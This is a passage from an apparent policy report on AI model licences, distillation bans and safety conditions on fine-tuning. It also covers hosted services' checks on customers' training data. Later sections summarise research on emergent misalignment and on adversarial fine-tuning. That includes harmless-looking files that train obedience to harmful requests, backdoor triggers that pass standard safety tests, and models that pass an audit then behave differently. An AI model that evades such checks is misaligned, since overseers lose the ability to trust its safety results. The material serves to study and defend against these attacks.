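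The Llama 4 licence allows Meta to terminate it for any breach, after which the user must "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". The termination clause does not mention derivatives, and another clause makes users the owners of the modifications they create. The user would probably have to delete a merged model, since it still contains much of Llama. The user could claim the right to keep an adapter, but would have no lawful copy of Llama to run it with. A smaller model distilled from Llama would contain no Llama Materials, so the user could plausibly go on using it.

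The licence also does not make clear whether a downstream user who has followed the terms keeps its permission if the health firm breaks them. Software licences usually let recipients who comply keep their rights, as the GNU General Public License (GPL) does. A licence for an AI model could do the same and also specify which kinds of derivative the offender must delete.

### Bans on training with outputs

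Companies that offer a model only as a hosted service don't release its weights, so its answers are the main thing a rival can copy. Many of these companies forbid customers to train other models on those answers. Under Anthropic's policy in April 2024, as Klyman recorded, users could not "Utilize prompts and results to train an AI model". Adobe, Aleph Alpha and Perplexity had similar bans.

Read literally, that wording covered any AI model, including a small program for sorting email. More recent descriptions are narrower. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of distillation to build competitors. A restriction on competitors allows more ordinary business uses, but people can disagree about who counts as a competitor. The health firm does not sell a general chatbot, but the provider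 might have its own health product.

The purpose of these bans is largely commercial, and Klyman lists them among the ways developers use their policies against competitors. There is also a safety argument for them, since a distilled model may have much of the original's ability without its refusals, and the original's provider cannot monitor how the distilled model is used.

However, the wording does not follow that argument very closely. A rival laboratory that carefully distilled a model and thoroughly tested the result would still break a ban on building competitors. A criminal who trained a small model to write scam messages would not be competing with the provider, so the provider would have to rely on its separate ban on fraud. A provider mainly concerned about harm would do better to copy OpenRAIL-M, which permits distillation and applies its use restrictions to the distilled model.

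The Llama 2 licence let developers fine-tune the model but forbade using it to improve other large language models. In the Llama 3.1 licence of July 2024, Meta replaced that ban with a requirement that any model improved this way carry the Llama name. According to Lambert, the Muse licence applies its terms to outputs as well as derivatives, which leaves developers unsure whether they can safely train on text the model generates.

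Any such clause is hard to apply to data written partly by a model and partly by people. Suppose the health firm already uses a closed model to draft replies, which nurses rewrite before sending. If it later fine-tunes an open-weight model on its archive of sent messages, some of the training data will come partly from the closed model. Unless the ban has a threshold, or an exception for text that people have substantially edited, fine-tuning on an ordinary business archive could breach it.

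### How far the restrictions agree

Providers agree on the main subjects of their restrictions much more than on the details. Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions in the 30 policies he compared in 2024. Misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 of the policies, as did harassment or abuse. Privacy, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21, but weapons in only 7. Anthropic's policy prohibited 69 uses, and that of Writer, a smaller company, prohibited 14.

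The figure of 127 probably exaggerates the disagreement, because Klyman generally counted a restriction only when a policy expressed it in nearly identical language. A policy that bans illegal content covers child abuse material without mentioning it. McDuff and colleagues' 2024 study sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 groups by meaning. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, while only some covered health or military uses.

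Clauses on the same subject can forbid different things. OpenRAIL-M prohibits using a model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". The Llama 2 and 3 policies prohibit harassment, abuse, threats and bullying. A true but scathing review of a surgeon might count as disparagement under OpenRAIL-M but would be hard to call bullying. In their 2025 study, McDuff and colleagues measured how many pairs of adjacent words the licences shared, and found that most licences overlapped with at least one other by 10% or more. This is weak evidence of agreement, since any two legal texts about harmful content will share some phrases.

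These differences matter to anyone who combines models. McDuff and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a product built from parts under different responsible-AI licences will most likely have to meet the stricter set of restrictions. A developer could identify the stricter set by comparing two lists if the clauses were standard, but may need a lawyer to decide which of two custom-worded harassment clauses is stricter.

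McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had released projects under such licences for their 2024 study. One said that licensing was outside the team's expertise and would have needed resources the team did not have. Another said they had left an existing licence unmodified because people find it hard to tell one licence from another. The researchers concluded that licences should share standard clauses but allow some choice, an approach they called "standardized customization".

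Their online licence generator puts this into practice with 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. About half of the people who created the 308 licences in the 2025 study customised the clauses, so many people evidently accept a standard set when a tool offers one. Those who customised chose more restrictions for models than for source code, and rarely restricted activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing physical harm. The 10 mandatory clauses appear in every licence, so their frequency is not evidence of what users prefer.

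Standard wording would be at least as useful in the definitions and termination clauses, which the 2025 comparison of licences did not cover. Even closely related licences differ in their wording. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence covers "Derivatives of the Model", while the OpenRAIL-M licence written by BigCode, the project behind the StarCoder models, covers "Modifications of the Model".

### The open-source objection

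Open-source software gives users four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to redistribute it and to distribute modified versions. A ban on particular uses contradicts the first, even if everybody agrees that those uses are bad, because the provider has decided in advance what people may do.

Requiring people to pass terms on is less of a problem in itself. The GPL does this too, but its terms preserve the four freedoms and do not let a distributor take them away. McDuff and colleagues warned in 2024 that someone who builds on GPL software may therefore be unable to release the result under an OpenRAIL licence. The objection is practical as well as moral, since conflicting licences stop people from combining freely available work.

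Supporters of use restrictions mostly concede that licences containing them are not open source. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* acknowledges that the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition because it restricts use, but says people are free to share, sell and adapt the model as long as they keep the restrictions. BigScience likewise uses "open" to mean royalty-free access and reuse. Some public bodies, such as PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, prefer very open models whose licences forbid unethical uses.

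McDuff and colleagues also defend such licences as an alternative to withholding a model. This is a good defence if the developer would otherwise have withheld it. If the developer would have been willing to use Apache 2.0, the licence restricts users without giving them a model they would otherwise lack. Lambert objects on commercial grounds. He expects many people to ignore the Muse licence, and he considers complex, non-standard terms an unnecessary risk for a laboratory that is trying to win users back.

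### From adapter to distilled model

Suppose the health firm's model only arranges appointments and explains the clinic's rules, so a ban on medical advice does not stop the project at the start.

The firm first trains an adapter, which both OpenRAIL-M and the Llama 4 licence allow. It runs the original model throughout training and whenever it uses the adapter to draft a reply, so the restrictions apply to its work whether or not the adapter meets the definition of a derivative. That definition starts to matter when the adapter goes to someone outside the firm.

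Next, the firm merges the adapter into the original weights to simplify its software. OpenRAIL-M covers the merged file as a modification, and the Llama 4 licence probably covers it because it still contains Llama Materials. The firm owns its changes under the Llama 4 licence, but it must still follow the terms on the rest of the file. If the firm also averages in a second health model, it must comply with that model's licence too.

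The firm can publish its work as an adapter or as a merged model, and the choice affects how the provider's terms reach third parties. Someone who downloads only the adapter still needs the original model, and will normally accept the provider's licence when downloading it. The provider then has a direct agreement with that person even if the firm forgot the flow-down clause. If the firm publishes a merged model, third parties get everything from the firm. Under OpenRAIL-M, the firm must write the 13 restrictions into its own licence, provide a copy of the original licence and mark the changed files. Under the Llama 4 licence, it must supply the agreement and the copyright notice, display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". A provider that wants its terms to carry over could encourage developers to publish adapters separately.

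Finally, the third party has the firm's model answer thousands of invented patient messages and trains a smaller model from another family on the answers. OpenRAIL-M treats the smaller model as a derivative because it is meant to perform similarly, so the restrictions and the flow-down duty still apply. The Llama 4 licence requires the third party to include "Llama" in the smaller model's name if it distributes the model. But the licence's use policy governs use of the Llama Materials, and the smaller model contains none, so the policy's restrictions might not apply to it. If the third party had copied the replies from a public website, without downloading the firm's model or accepting any terms, it could argue that OpenRAIL-M did not bind it either, despite that licence's broad definition of a derivative.

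## Making safety measures a condition of fine-tuning

A use restriction limits what the health firm may do with the model, while a safety condition requires the firm to take a precaution, such as testing its fine-tuned version before release, even if nobody would misuse it. Road law similarly limits how fast people may drive and requires them to have their cars' brakes inspected.

A provider can check whether a developer ran a required test by asking for the results before release. It is harder to show that a developer broke a use restriction, because the provider needs evidence of what people did with the model and usually gets it after the harm. However, a required test is an expense for every developer, including the many who would have done no damage without it, whereas a ban on fraud costs an honest developer nothing.

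Qi and colleagues proposed safety checks, defined by the provider, that leave developers free to choose how to train. Their other proposals prescribe the training itself. Developers would have to use a method that penalises moving away from the original model, or mix safety examples, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, into their own data. A developer can follow these requirements exactly and still end up with an unsafe model.

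Stanford HAI similarly suggested that operators of hosted services could make such measures a condition of access to fine-tuning. It also warned in January 2024 that no existing measure was foolproof. Researchers have since improved a good deal on the early results, though not for every model or every kind of harm.

### Penalising drift from the original model

Ordinary fine-tuning tries to reduce a single number, the task loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers in the training data. A drift penalty adds a second term:

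total loss = task loss + λ × D_KL(fine-tuned model, original model)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. At each point in a text, the training software compares the new model's probabilities with those of the original, which stays fixed:

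D_KL = sum over all possible tokens of p_new × ln(p_new / p_original)

The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose the original model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the fine-tuned model uses each word 50% of the time. The divergence for that first word is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily drift is penalised. At λ = 0.1, the shift from "Sorry" to "Sure" adds about 0.05 to the loss, so training will make that change only if it reduces the task loss by more than 0.05. With a very large λ, the model hardly learns anything. If a licence required "a KL penalty" without fixing λ, a developer could comply by setting λ to a millionth, which would make the penalty negligible.

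The licence would also have to specify the text on which to calculate the penalty. Qi and colleagues mentioned the penalty together with a set of red-teaming prompts, which are requests written to provoke bad behaviour. Calculating it only on such prompts would leave the model freer to learn the customer's task, but would protect it mainly against requests that resemble those prompts.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, calculated the penalty on the customer's training data instead. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow field starts to behave badly in others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical advice, then had an AI judge mark its answers to general questions. A penalty at λ = 0.1 cut the share of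 misaligned answers from 19.75% to 1.58%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the penalty also cut misalignment by about 90% or more after training on bad legal advice, bad security advice and insecure code.

The penalty adds little computing time. When the developer trains an adapter, the software can get the original model's probabilities by switching the adapter off and rerunning the text. The larger drawback is that the penalty can prevent the model from learning some tasks. Kaczér and colleagues devised an algebra task in which the usual symbols swap meanings. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the altered versions, but with the penalty it stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model trained with the penalty did slightly better than the one trained without it. A licence that fixed λ at 0.1 for everyone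 would therefore barely affect some developers and stop others completely, and it would be hard to tell in advance which.

Even if the firm trains on its own machines, a provider with both sets of weights could measure the drift afterwards by calculating their divergence on an agreed set of prompts. A limit on measured drift would be easier to check than a prescribed method. It would be crude, though, because it would also count harmless changes, such as refusing in a friendlier tone.

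### Mixing in safety examples

Qi and colleagues tried this remedy on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data cut the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, adding 500 brought it to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 brought it to 22.1%. All three rates were still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. The last two differ by only about eight answers out of 330, which is too few to show that 1,000 examples were worse than 500.

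The same remedy made a bigger difference when the training data was malicious. After training on 100 harmful examples the rate was 91.8%, and mixing in 100 safety examples reduced it to 23.0%, though again the model did not recover fully. Qi and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make the original model safe, and a few examples of refusals are a poor substitute for that.

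Better safety examples are much more effective. The ideal examples would be those the provider used in its own safety training, but providers rarely publish them. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model write its own replacements. They prompted the model for safety-related requests, recorded its answers, filtered out the poor requests, and used a second model to find unsafe answers, which they then revised. These examples made up 10% of the training data. The table shows the average share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on five ordinary tasks with these examples or with one of two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis.

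| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | Model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.95% | 14.01% | 2.53% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 6.28% | 31.60% | 3.62% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 16.41% | 42.21% | 11.78% | 10.70% |
| Mistral (7B) | 45.54% | 43.42% | 12.81% | 13.68% |

Llama 3's own examples cut its harmful answers by more than nine-tenths. On one set of trick requests, it ended up safer than before fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from revising the unsafe answers. When Fang and colleagues only deleted them, the average rate of harmful answers was 4.99%. For OLMo 2, the only one of the four models whose developer had published the original safety data, the substitute worked about as well as the original data. Qwen2.5 improved much less and still gave harmful answers to more than one request in ten.

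Accuracy on the customer's task mostly changed by less than a percentage point. Mistral's fell more, by about four points on medical exam questions and nine on a test of pronouns. A health firm that had built on Mistral might reasonably object to a clause requiring a safety measure that made its model less accurate on medical questions.

The BeaverTails column is the most useful one for a licence drafter because it shows how a sensible clause could have backfired. In 2023 a licence might reasonably have required developers to mix in a public safety dataset, but a developer who complied by using BeaverTails could have made Llama 3 five times as harmful as it would have been with no safety data. Fang and colleagues blame low-quality and noisy examples. *DataRx* (2026) also reports that adding more BeaverTails data made models less safe after fine-tuning on school mathematics. A small amount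 of Aegis helped a lot, but adding more sometimes undid part of the gain. Using too many self-written examples could also make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of these examples from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers to the trick requests rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after mathematics training.

General safety examples can also miss the harm that matters to a particular customer. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned acceptable behaviour in a research setting and then repeated it in a privacy-sensitive setting where it was wrong. Adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the customer's examples four to one. The health firm could have a similar problem if it trained its model to quote freely from a patient's record when writing to that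 patient. The model might then also quote the record to a relative who asks.

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by adding harmless questions and answers that a well-behaved model predicted well and deliberately misaligned models predicted poorly, leaving out refusals. Adding 5% of such data cut emergent misalignment by 94.3% on average, and the model could still learn the swapped algebra. Few customers would want to train several misaligned models to select their data, but a provider could do it once and give every customer the resulting file.

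These are reasons not to write a particular recipe into a licence that may last for years. A provider could instead refer to a dataset that it supplies and has tested with the model. Stanford HAI wanted customers to receive the tools to restore safety measures after fine-tuning, and found that most companies kept their tools private even when they released the model. Requiring developers to restore safeguards is hard to justify if the provider withholds the data that would let them do it.

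### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

Among actual licences, the chip company NVIDIA's Open Model License comes closest to a safety condition. The June 2024 version had no such term among its conditions for use. By April 2025, NVIDIA had added a term that automatically ended a user's rights if they bypassed, disabled or reduced the effectiveness of a safety guardrail in the model.

Read strictly, that rule was harsh on anyone who fine-tuned the model. It applied regardless of intent, and ordinary training on harmless data can weaken refusals. If trained refusals count as a guardrail "contained in the Model", a developer could have lost its licence without knowing, and adding a filter would not have saved the licence.

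NVIDIA (2025) softened the clause in the version of 24 October 2025. Users now lose their rights only if they weaken a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This turns the ban into something like a duty to maintain safety. The health firm may let the model's refusals weaken if it replaces them with a comparable safeguard, such as a separate program that screens requests and replies. It can choose a safeguard that suits patients better than the original did.

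The clause does not define "substantially similar", set a test or name anybody to decide. A firm therefore cannot tell from the licence whether a filter that blocks 90% of what the model used to refuse is similar enough. Termination is still automatic, with no period to fix the fault. The clause is also weaker once a firm passes the model on, because it protects guardrails in the model that NVIDIA shared. A third party who removed the health firm's replacement filter could argue that the filter was never part of that model. A separate NVIDIA (2025) licence, for what NVIDIA calls community models, avoids some of this difficulty by also prohibiting the removal of guardrails from derivatives.

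NVIDIA has since moved most of its main model families to licences without the clause. NVIDIA (2025) left it out of a licence for its Nemotron language models dated 15 December 2025, less than two months after softening it. NVIDIA (2026) also left it out of the general agreement released on 2 April. Both documents grant irrevocable rights that end only if the user brings certain copyright or patent lawsuits, so NVIDIA has no express power to terminate the licence of someone who removes every safeguard.

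In May 2026 NVIDIA went further and said that future releases in four model families would use OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. In the Linux Foundation's announcement (2026), an NVIDIA vice president gave the reason as "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models at scale". The announcement does not mention guardrails. NVIDIA may have decided that the clause did no good, or dropped it along with other unusual terms because customers' lawyers disliked them.

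NVIDIA's open-source page still lists the older licence, alongside Apache 2.0, for the company's robotics, weather and biology model families. The biology family includes models for medical reasoning, so a health firm could still come across the guardrail clause.

### AI2's impact reports

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit, tried a milder condition. AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) requires anyone releasing a derivative model or dataset to complete a Derivative Impact Report first, or to send AI2 similar information in writing. AI2 may publish what it receives. In its summary of the licences, AI2 describes the report as a form that takes a few minutes and depends on the developer's honesty.

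AI2 rated each model or dataset as low, medium or high risk, and the terms varied with the rating. Users could share low-risk items and their own versions of them, but only their own versions of medium-risk items. They could share neither for high-risk items, so no report was necessary for those.

Dumas, Nam and colleagues, in *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, say the reports should cover intended uses, data sources, funding and energy consumption. The licence itself requires only the intended uses. Neither the paper nor the licence includes a safety test. The health firm could satisfy the clause by truthfully reporting that its model drafts replies to patients, without checking whether the model still refuses to help with fraud.

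Still, the clause deals well with developers' weak incentive to report anything unflattering, a problem that tougher clauses would share. Under the ImpACT licence, anyone who sues another party over information in that party's report immediately loses their own licence. A developer who commits a material breach has 30 days after notice to fix it. If the breach concerns a prohibited use and the developer does not fix it, AI2 may name the developer publicly. Dumas and colleagues intended this sort of community pressure to be the main means of enforcement, with lawsuits in support.

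AI2 applied the licence to its Dolma training dataset in August 2023 and replaced it eight months later with one that mainly requires attribution. *Making a switch* (2024) reports that researchers had used Dolma in unexpected ways, for example to train multilingual models, and had told AI2 that such work needed a more flexible licence. AI2 did not single out the licence's reporting requirement as a burden, and a form that takes a few minutes was probably less of an obstacle than the use restrictions and the duty to pass them on. AI2 did not announce that it was withdrawing the ImpACT licences altogether, but it did not use them for the OLMo models, for which it had designed them.

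### A clause with a number in it

Neither NVIDIA's clause nor AI2's has a threshold that an outsider could check. One that did might read:

> You may release a fine-tuned version only if its share of harmful answers on the provider's safety test is no more than two percentage points above the original model's. Before release, you must run the test on both the original model and the exact files you are releasing, with the same settings and judge. You must publish both results.

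Suppose the original gives harmful answers 5.5% of the time, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did before its Alpaca training, and the test has 330 prompts, like that of Qi and colleagues. The prompts are only a sample of all the harmful requests people might make, so each result has a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.055 and n = 330, the uncertainty in a single measurement is about 2.5 percentage points, which is already larger than the rise the clause allows.

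Comparing two models adds the uncertainty of both. If the provider measured the original on one set of 330 prompts and the firm tested its version on another, a model that had not changed at all would fail about one time in eight. A model whose true rate had risen by four points, double the limit, would pass about one time in six. To get the margin on the difference down to two points takes about 1,000 prompts for each model:

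1.96 × √(2 × 0.055 × 0.945 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020

Even then, the clause has to state whether an inconclusive result counts for or against the firm. If the firm fails only when the evidence clearly shows a rise above two points, some models that exceed the limit will pass. If the firm has to show that the rise is clearly below two points, a model with no real rise would pass only about half the time when tested on 1,000 prompts. For an 80% chance of passing, the firm would need about 2,000 prompts for each model.

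Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed, because most prompts get the same verdict from each model and only the disagreements add uncertainty. If the models disagreed on 5% of the prompts, about 480 prompts would give a margin of error of two percentage points. A drafter should therefore require that both models be tested on the same, sufficiently large set of prompts.

A model could also become much more willing to help with fraud while its overall rate barely changed and stayed within the limit. Separate limits for each category would need hundreds of prompts in each, because with only 30, the margin of error at a rate of 5.5% is about eight percentage points.

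A firm that fails the test could also retrain the model with a different random seed, which Cao and colleagues found can shift the result by several points, and release whichever version passes. This is fine if that version really is better, but after ten attempts it may have passed only because the test prompts happened to suit it. Using fresh prompts for each retest would fix this.

The clause also has to require every developer to measure the rise from the original model. Otherwise the third party could fine-tune the health firm's version, measure from there and add another two points, and the next developer could do the same.

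Finally, the clause needs to limit unnecessary refusals, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training on difficult harmful prompts alone left an 8-billion-parameter model refusing about a third of ordinary harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks reduced this to 14–17%, while the success rate of real attacks rose by three to five percentage points. Patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses and drug interactions, and a model that refuses to answer them could also do harm.

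### Who chooses the test and who pays

If the firm should not pick its own test, the provider is the obvious alternative. It knows what it trained the original model to refuse, and it can give every developer the same test. But the provider may also compete with the firm, and could set a test that its own products pass easily. An independent body would be more neutral, but it would need funding.

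Publishing the safety test lets developers prepare for it honestly, but also lets them train their models on the answers. Keeping it secret prevents that, but then someone other than the developer has to run it, and the developer must hand over its model or give the tester access. A provider could publish part of the test for practice and keep the rest secret for checking. On a hosted service, the operator can run the whole test automatically.

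Most tests of this kind use an AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and this judge needs as much attention as the prompts. Kaczér and colleagues repeated some of their scoring with a stronger judge and found that the ranking of the methods stayed much the same, though the absolute scores could shift. This is a good reason for the clause to limit the rise in harmful answers over the original model, using the same judge for both, rather than set a fixed ceiling of, say, 7.5%. The licence should also provide for a replacement judge, because providers shut down hosted models and a licence for downloaded weights may outlast several of them.

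Running a few thousand prompts is cheap for a company that can afford to fine-tune. Writing good prompts, checking the judge's decisions and retraining after a failure take much more work, and that work doesn't shrink with the size of the developer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the safety tests that the developers of a small Brazilian Portuguese model chose for themselves. During development, the tests had 16 or 34 prompts. As the developers varied the mix of training data, the safety score moved from 93.8% to 87.5% and back. With 16 prompts, each of those changes amounts to a single answer, and the developers acknowledged that the swings were not conclusive. They later used a larger test of 218 prompts, and they report that their AI judge failed silently.

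A project like that could probably comply with a condition if the provider supplied the prompts, the judge and a program to run them, though it would still need a version in Portuguese. Without such help, the condition would favour large companies, and small developers would either ignore it or choose a model with a permissive licence. The provider could also limit the duty to public releases and products with many users, so a student could experiment privately without testing every attempt.

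Passing the test would be evidence that the model had kept its safeguards for the kinds of request, languages and formats tested. It would be weaker evidence that the safeguards would hold in long conversations, or in a product that connects the model to patients' records. A developer acting in bad faith can also make a model pass an audit and behave differently afterwards.

The health firm's most serious risk is probably bad medical advice, which a test of general harmful requests hardly covers. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on harmful medical advice, their selected examples almost eliminated misaligned answers to general questions. But the model still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, about the same as with no protection, and the drift penalty lowered that figure only to 36%. A safety condition for this firm would therefore have to include medical questions.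 Clinicians would have to help write them and check the marking, and this would probably cost more than the rest of the test.

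## Checking customers' data and models on a hosted service, and the cost to privacy

A company that hosts fine-tuning has both the customer's data and the finished model, so it can check them and refuse to deploy a model that fails. If the health-software firm uses a host that accepts medical data, the host can enforce its terms before any patient uses the model, but only because it holds the patients' messages.

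### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks that its Azure service applies to fine-tuning of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Before training starts, the service scans the customer's file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing.

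If the file passes, Azure trains the model and tests it before the customer can deploy it. The test simulates a conversation and measures how often the model's answers contain harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, Azure withholds the model, tells the customer which categories the model failed and waives the charge for training. Customers can't avoid the test by pausing a job early, because Microsoft also evaluates the safety of a partly trained model before they can deploy it.

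Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers cannot change them. The service logs only whether the model is deployable. That limits what Microsoft learns about the customer, but it also leaves little evidence of why a model failed or how well the test works.

The checks also cover only four categories, fewer than a typical acceptable use policy. They leave out fraud and malware, where Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals especially. They also leave out bad medical advice, so the health firm's model could pass both checks and wrongly tell a patient to double a dose.

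OpenAI's test of finished models is broader. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including instructions for illicit acts and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if a model fails any one of them. Customers can look up which categories failed. OpenAI still advises them to run their own tests, and that advice will remain in place after it finishes winding down its fine-tuning service.

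OpenAI scans the training file too. According to an error message that a customer quoted in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, OpenAI may reject a file because it contains too many examples that violate the usage policies or because it is an attempt to create model outputs that violate them.

Thinking Machines Lab's terms for Tinker allow it to review customers' content, by software or by hand, but do not require it to.

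### Customers whose data failed

Several customers have complained that these checks reject harmless data. The customer who started *Fine-tuning blocked* had used the same file to fine-tune GPT-3.5 without trouble, but OpenAI rejected it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The customer had already run every entry through OpenAI's moderation model at a very strict setting, which flagged nothing.

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported that a model for planning data analysis had failed the test OpenAI runs after fine-tuning. The customer then repeated an earlier run whose model had passed, using the same data, settings and random seed, and the new model failed. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. This is the most persuasive of the complaints, because OpenAI evidently found something to fix.

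Two complaints about Azure are harder to judge. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, explained that an organisation needed violent examples to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but the training scan still rejected the data. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported that Azure rejected a file that included film and television dialogue for violence, even after Cohen removed everything that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. However, the script Cohen posted sets a strict threshold but never uses it, so the cleaning was less thorough than it looks.

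These complaints are anecdotes and cannot be used to estimate how often the checks go wrong, because nobody else in the threads saw the data and customers whose jobs succeed have no reason to post. In the two Azure cases the scanner may have worked as intended, since the files probably did contain violent language. But a scan for violent text does not show what the model will do with that text. A model meant to recognise threats, for example, has to be trained on threats. The health firm has the same problem if patients write about harming themselves and it wants its model to respond well.

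Cohen also complained that Azure did not identify the offending lines. Identifying them would save honest customers a lot of work but would also let dishonest customers edit a file line by line until it passed.

### Better detection needs closer reading

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested moderation tools on 100 openly harmful examples, each an instruction paired with a harmful answer. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 of the instructions, and two other widely used tools, Detoxify and Perspective, flagged 6 and 4. Of the answers, OpenAI's tool flagged 21, Detoxify 27 and Perspective 17. OpenAI's scan of fine-tuning data, which may have used a more cautious threshold, flagged none. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score.

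The tools have changed since then, but the reason for the gap probably hasn't. A polite request for help with a crime may contain no abusive words, so a tool has to assess what the request means. Assessing each example separately may still not be enough. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that looked harmless individually but together trained the model to obey harmful requests, and every tool they tried, including GPT-4, let them through. To catch such a file, a checker has to assess what the examples would teach together. Better detection can therefore require software or people to read the customer's data more closely.

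Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much that reading helps. They had an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, investigate each fine-tuning job and give it a risk score from 0 to 10. Depending on the experiment, the agent could read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, or run Qi and colleagues' test of 330 harmful prompts. It could also adapt that test to something it noticed in the data, such as an unusual instruction in every example.

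Eight of the jobs were known attacks and five were harmless, and the agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools. The researchers deliberately used difficult attacks, all of which ordinary content moderation had missed. The table shows how often the agent caught an attack when the researchers set the threshold to allow false alarms in 1% or 5% of the audits of harmless jobs.

| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
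|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including a summary of the whole file and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The data helped mainly because the agent could use it to choose its questions. A model that had learned to misbehave only after a particular phrase looked safe in the standard test, and the agent could provoke the behaviour only after finding the phrase in the training file.

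The headline figure of 56.2% is less reliable than it looks, because there were only 100 harmless audits for each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one audit. With every tool except the ability to run code, the agent caught only 4.2% at that rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, removing that ability made almost no difference (59.5% against 60.1%). The large gap at 1% is therefore probably due more to the scores of one or two harmless audits than to the value of running code. The advantage of combining the data with tests of the model is more convincing, because it appears at both rates.

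### What a small error rate does to honest customers

Suppose a host receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

abusive jobs flagged = 10 × 0.90 = 9

innocent jobs flagged = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The detector flags about 109 jobs, of which only 9, or 8%, are abusive, and it misses one abusive job. If the host's staff read the data behind every flagged job, they will read the data of about 100 innocent customers.

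A detector with these error rates would be far better than the agent that Egler and colleagues tested. With that agent's best result, the host would catch between 5 and 6 of the 10 abusive jobs and flag about 100 innocent ones. With some sets of tools, the agent caught over 40% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, but the false-alarm result came from 100 audits of only five harmless models. Even if those audits were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, or 300 innocent jobs in 10,000.

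The result depends heavily on how common abuse is. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were abusive, the same detector would flag 90 guilty customers and 99 innocent ones. In the original example, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 9 guilty customers and 10 innocent ones. A host could try to achieve this by running a second automatic check on the flagged jobs before any person saw them. If that check cleared 90% of the innocent jobs and kept 90% of the abusive ones, staff would review about 8 abusive jobs and 10 innocent ones. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, because if both react to violent words, for example, the second will repeat the first's errors.

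False alarms would also affect some customers more than others. A scan for self-harm will rarely flag files from a firm that sorts invoices, but it may flag every file from a crisis line or a hospital. The flagged passages are also likely to be the most private ones, so a reviewer who opened only those lines of the health firm's file would still read the messages about suicide.

When the Azure checks flag a job, they fail it instead of sending the data for human review. This protects the data but leaves an honest customer without a model. If that customer appeals, somebody may have to look at the data after all.

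### What the host holds and who may read it

A training file is often more sensitive than an ordinary request because the customer has collected its best examples in one place. Microsoft advertises its service with the example of DraftWise, a legal technology company that fine-tuned models on proprietary legal data to help lawyers draft contracts. A software company might upload unreleased source code, and a manufacturer might upload records of production-line faults. The health firm's file contains thousands of conversations between patients and the people treating them.

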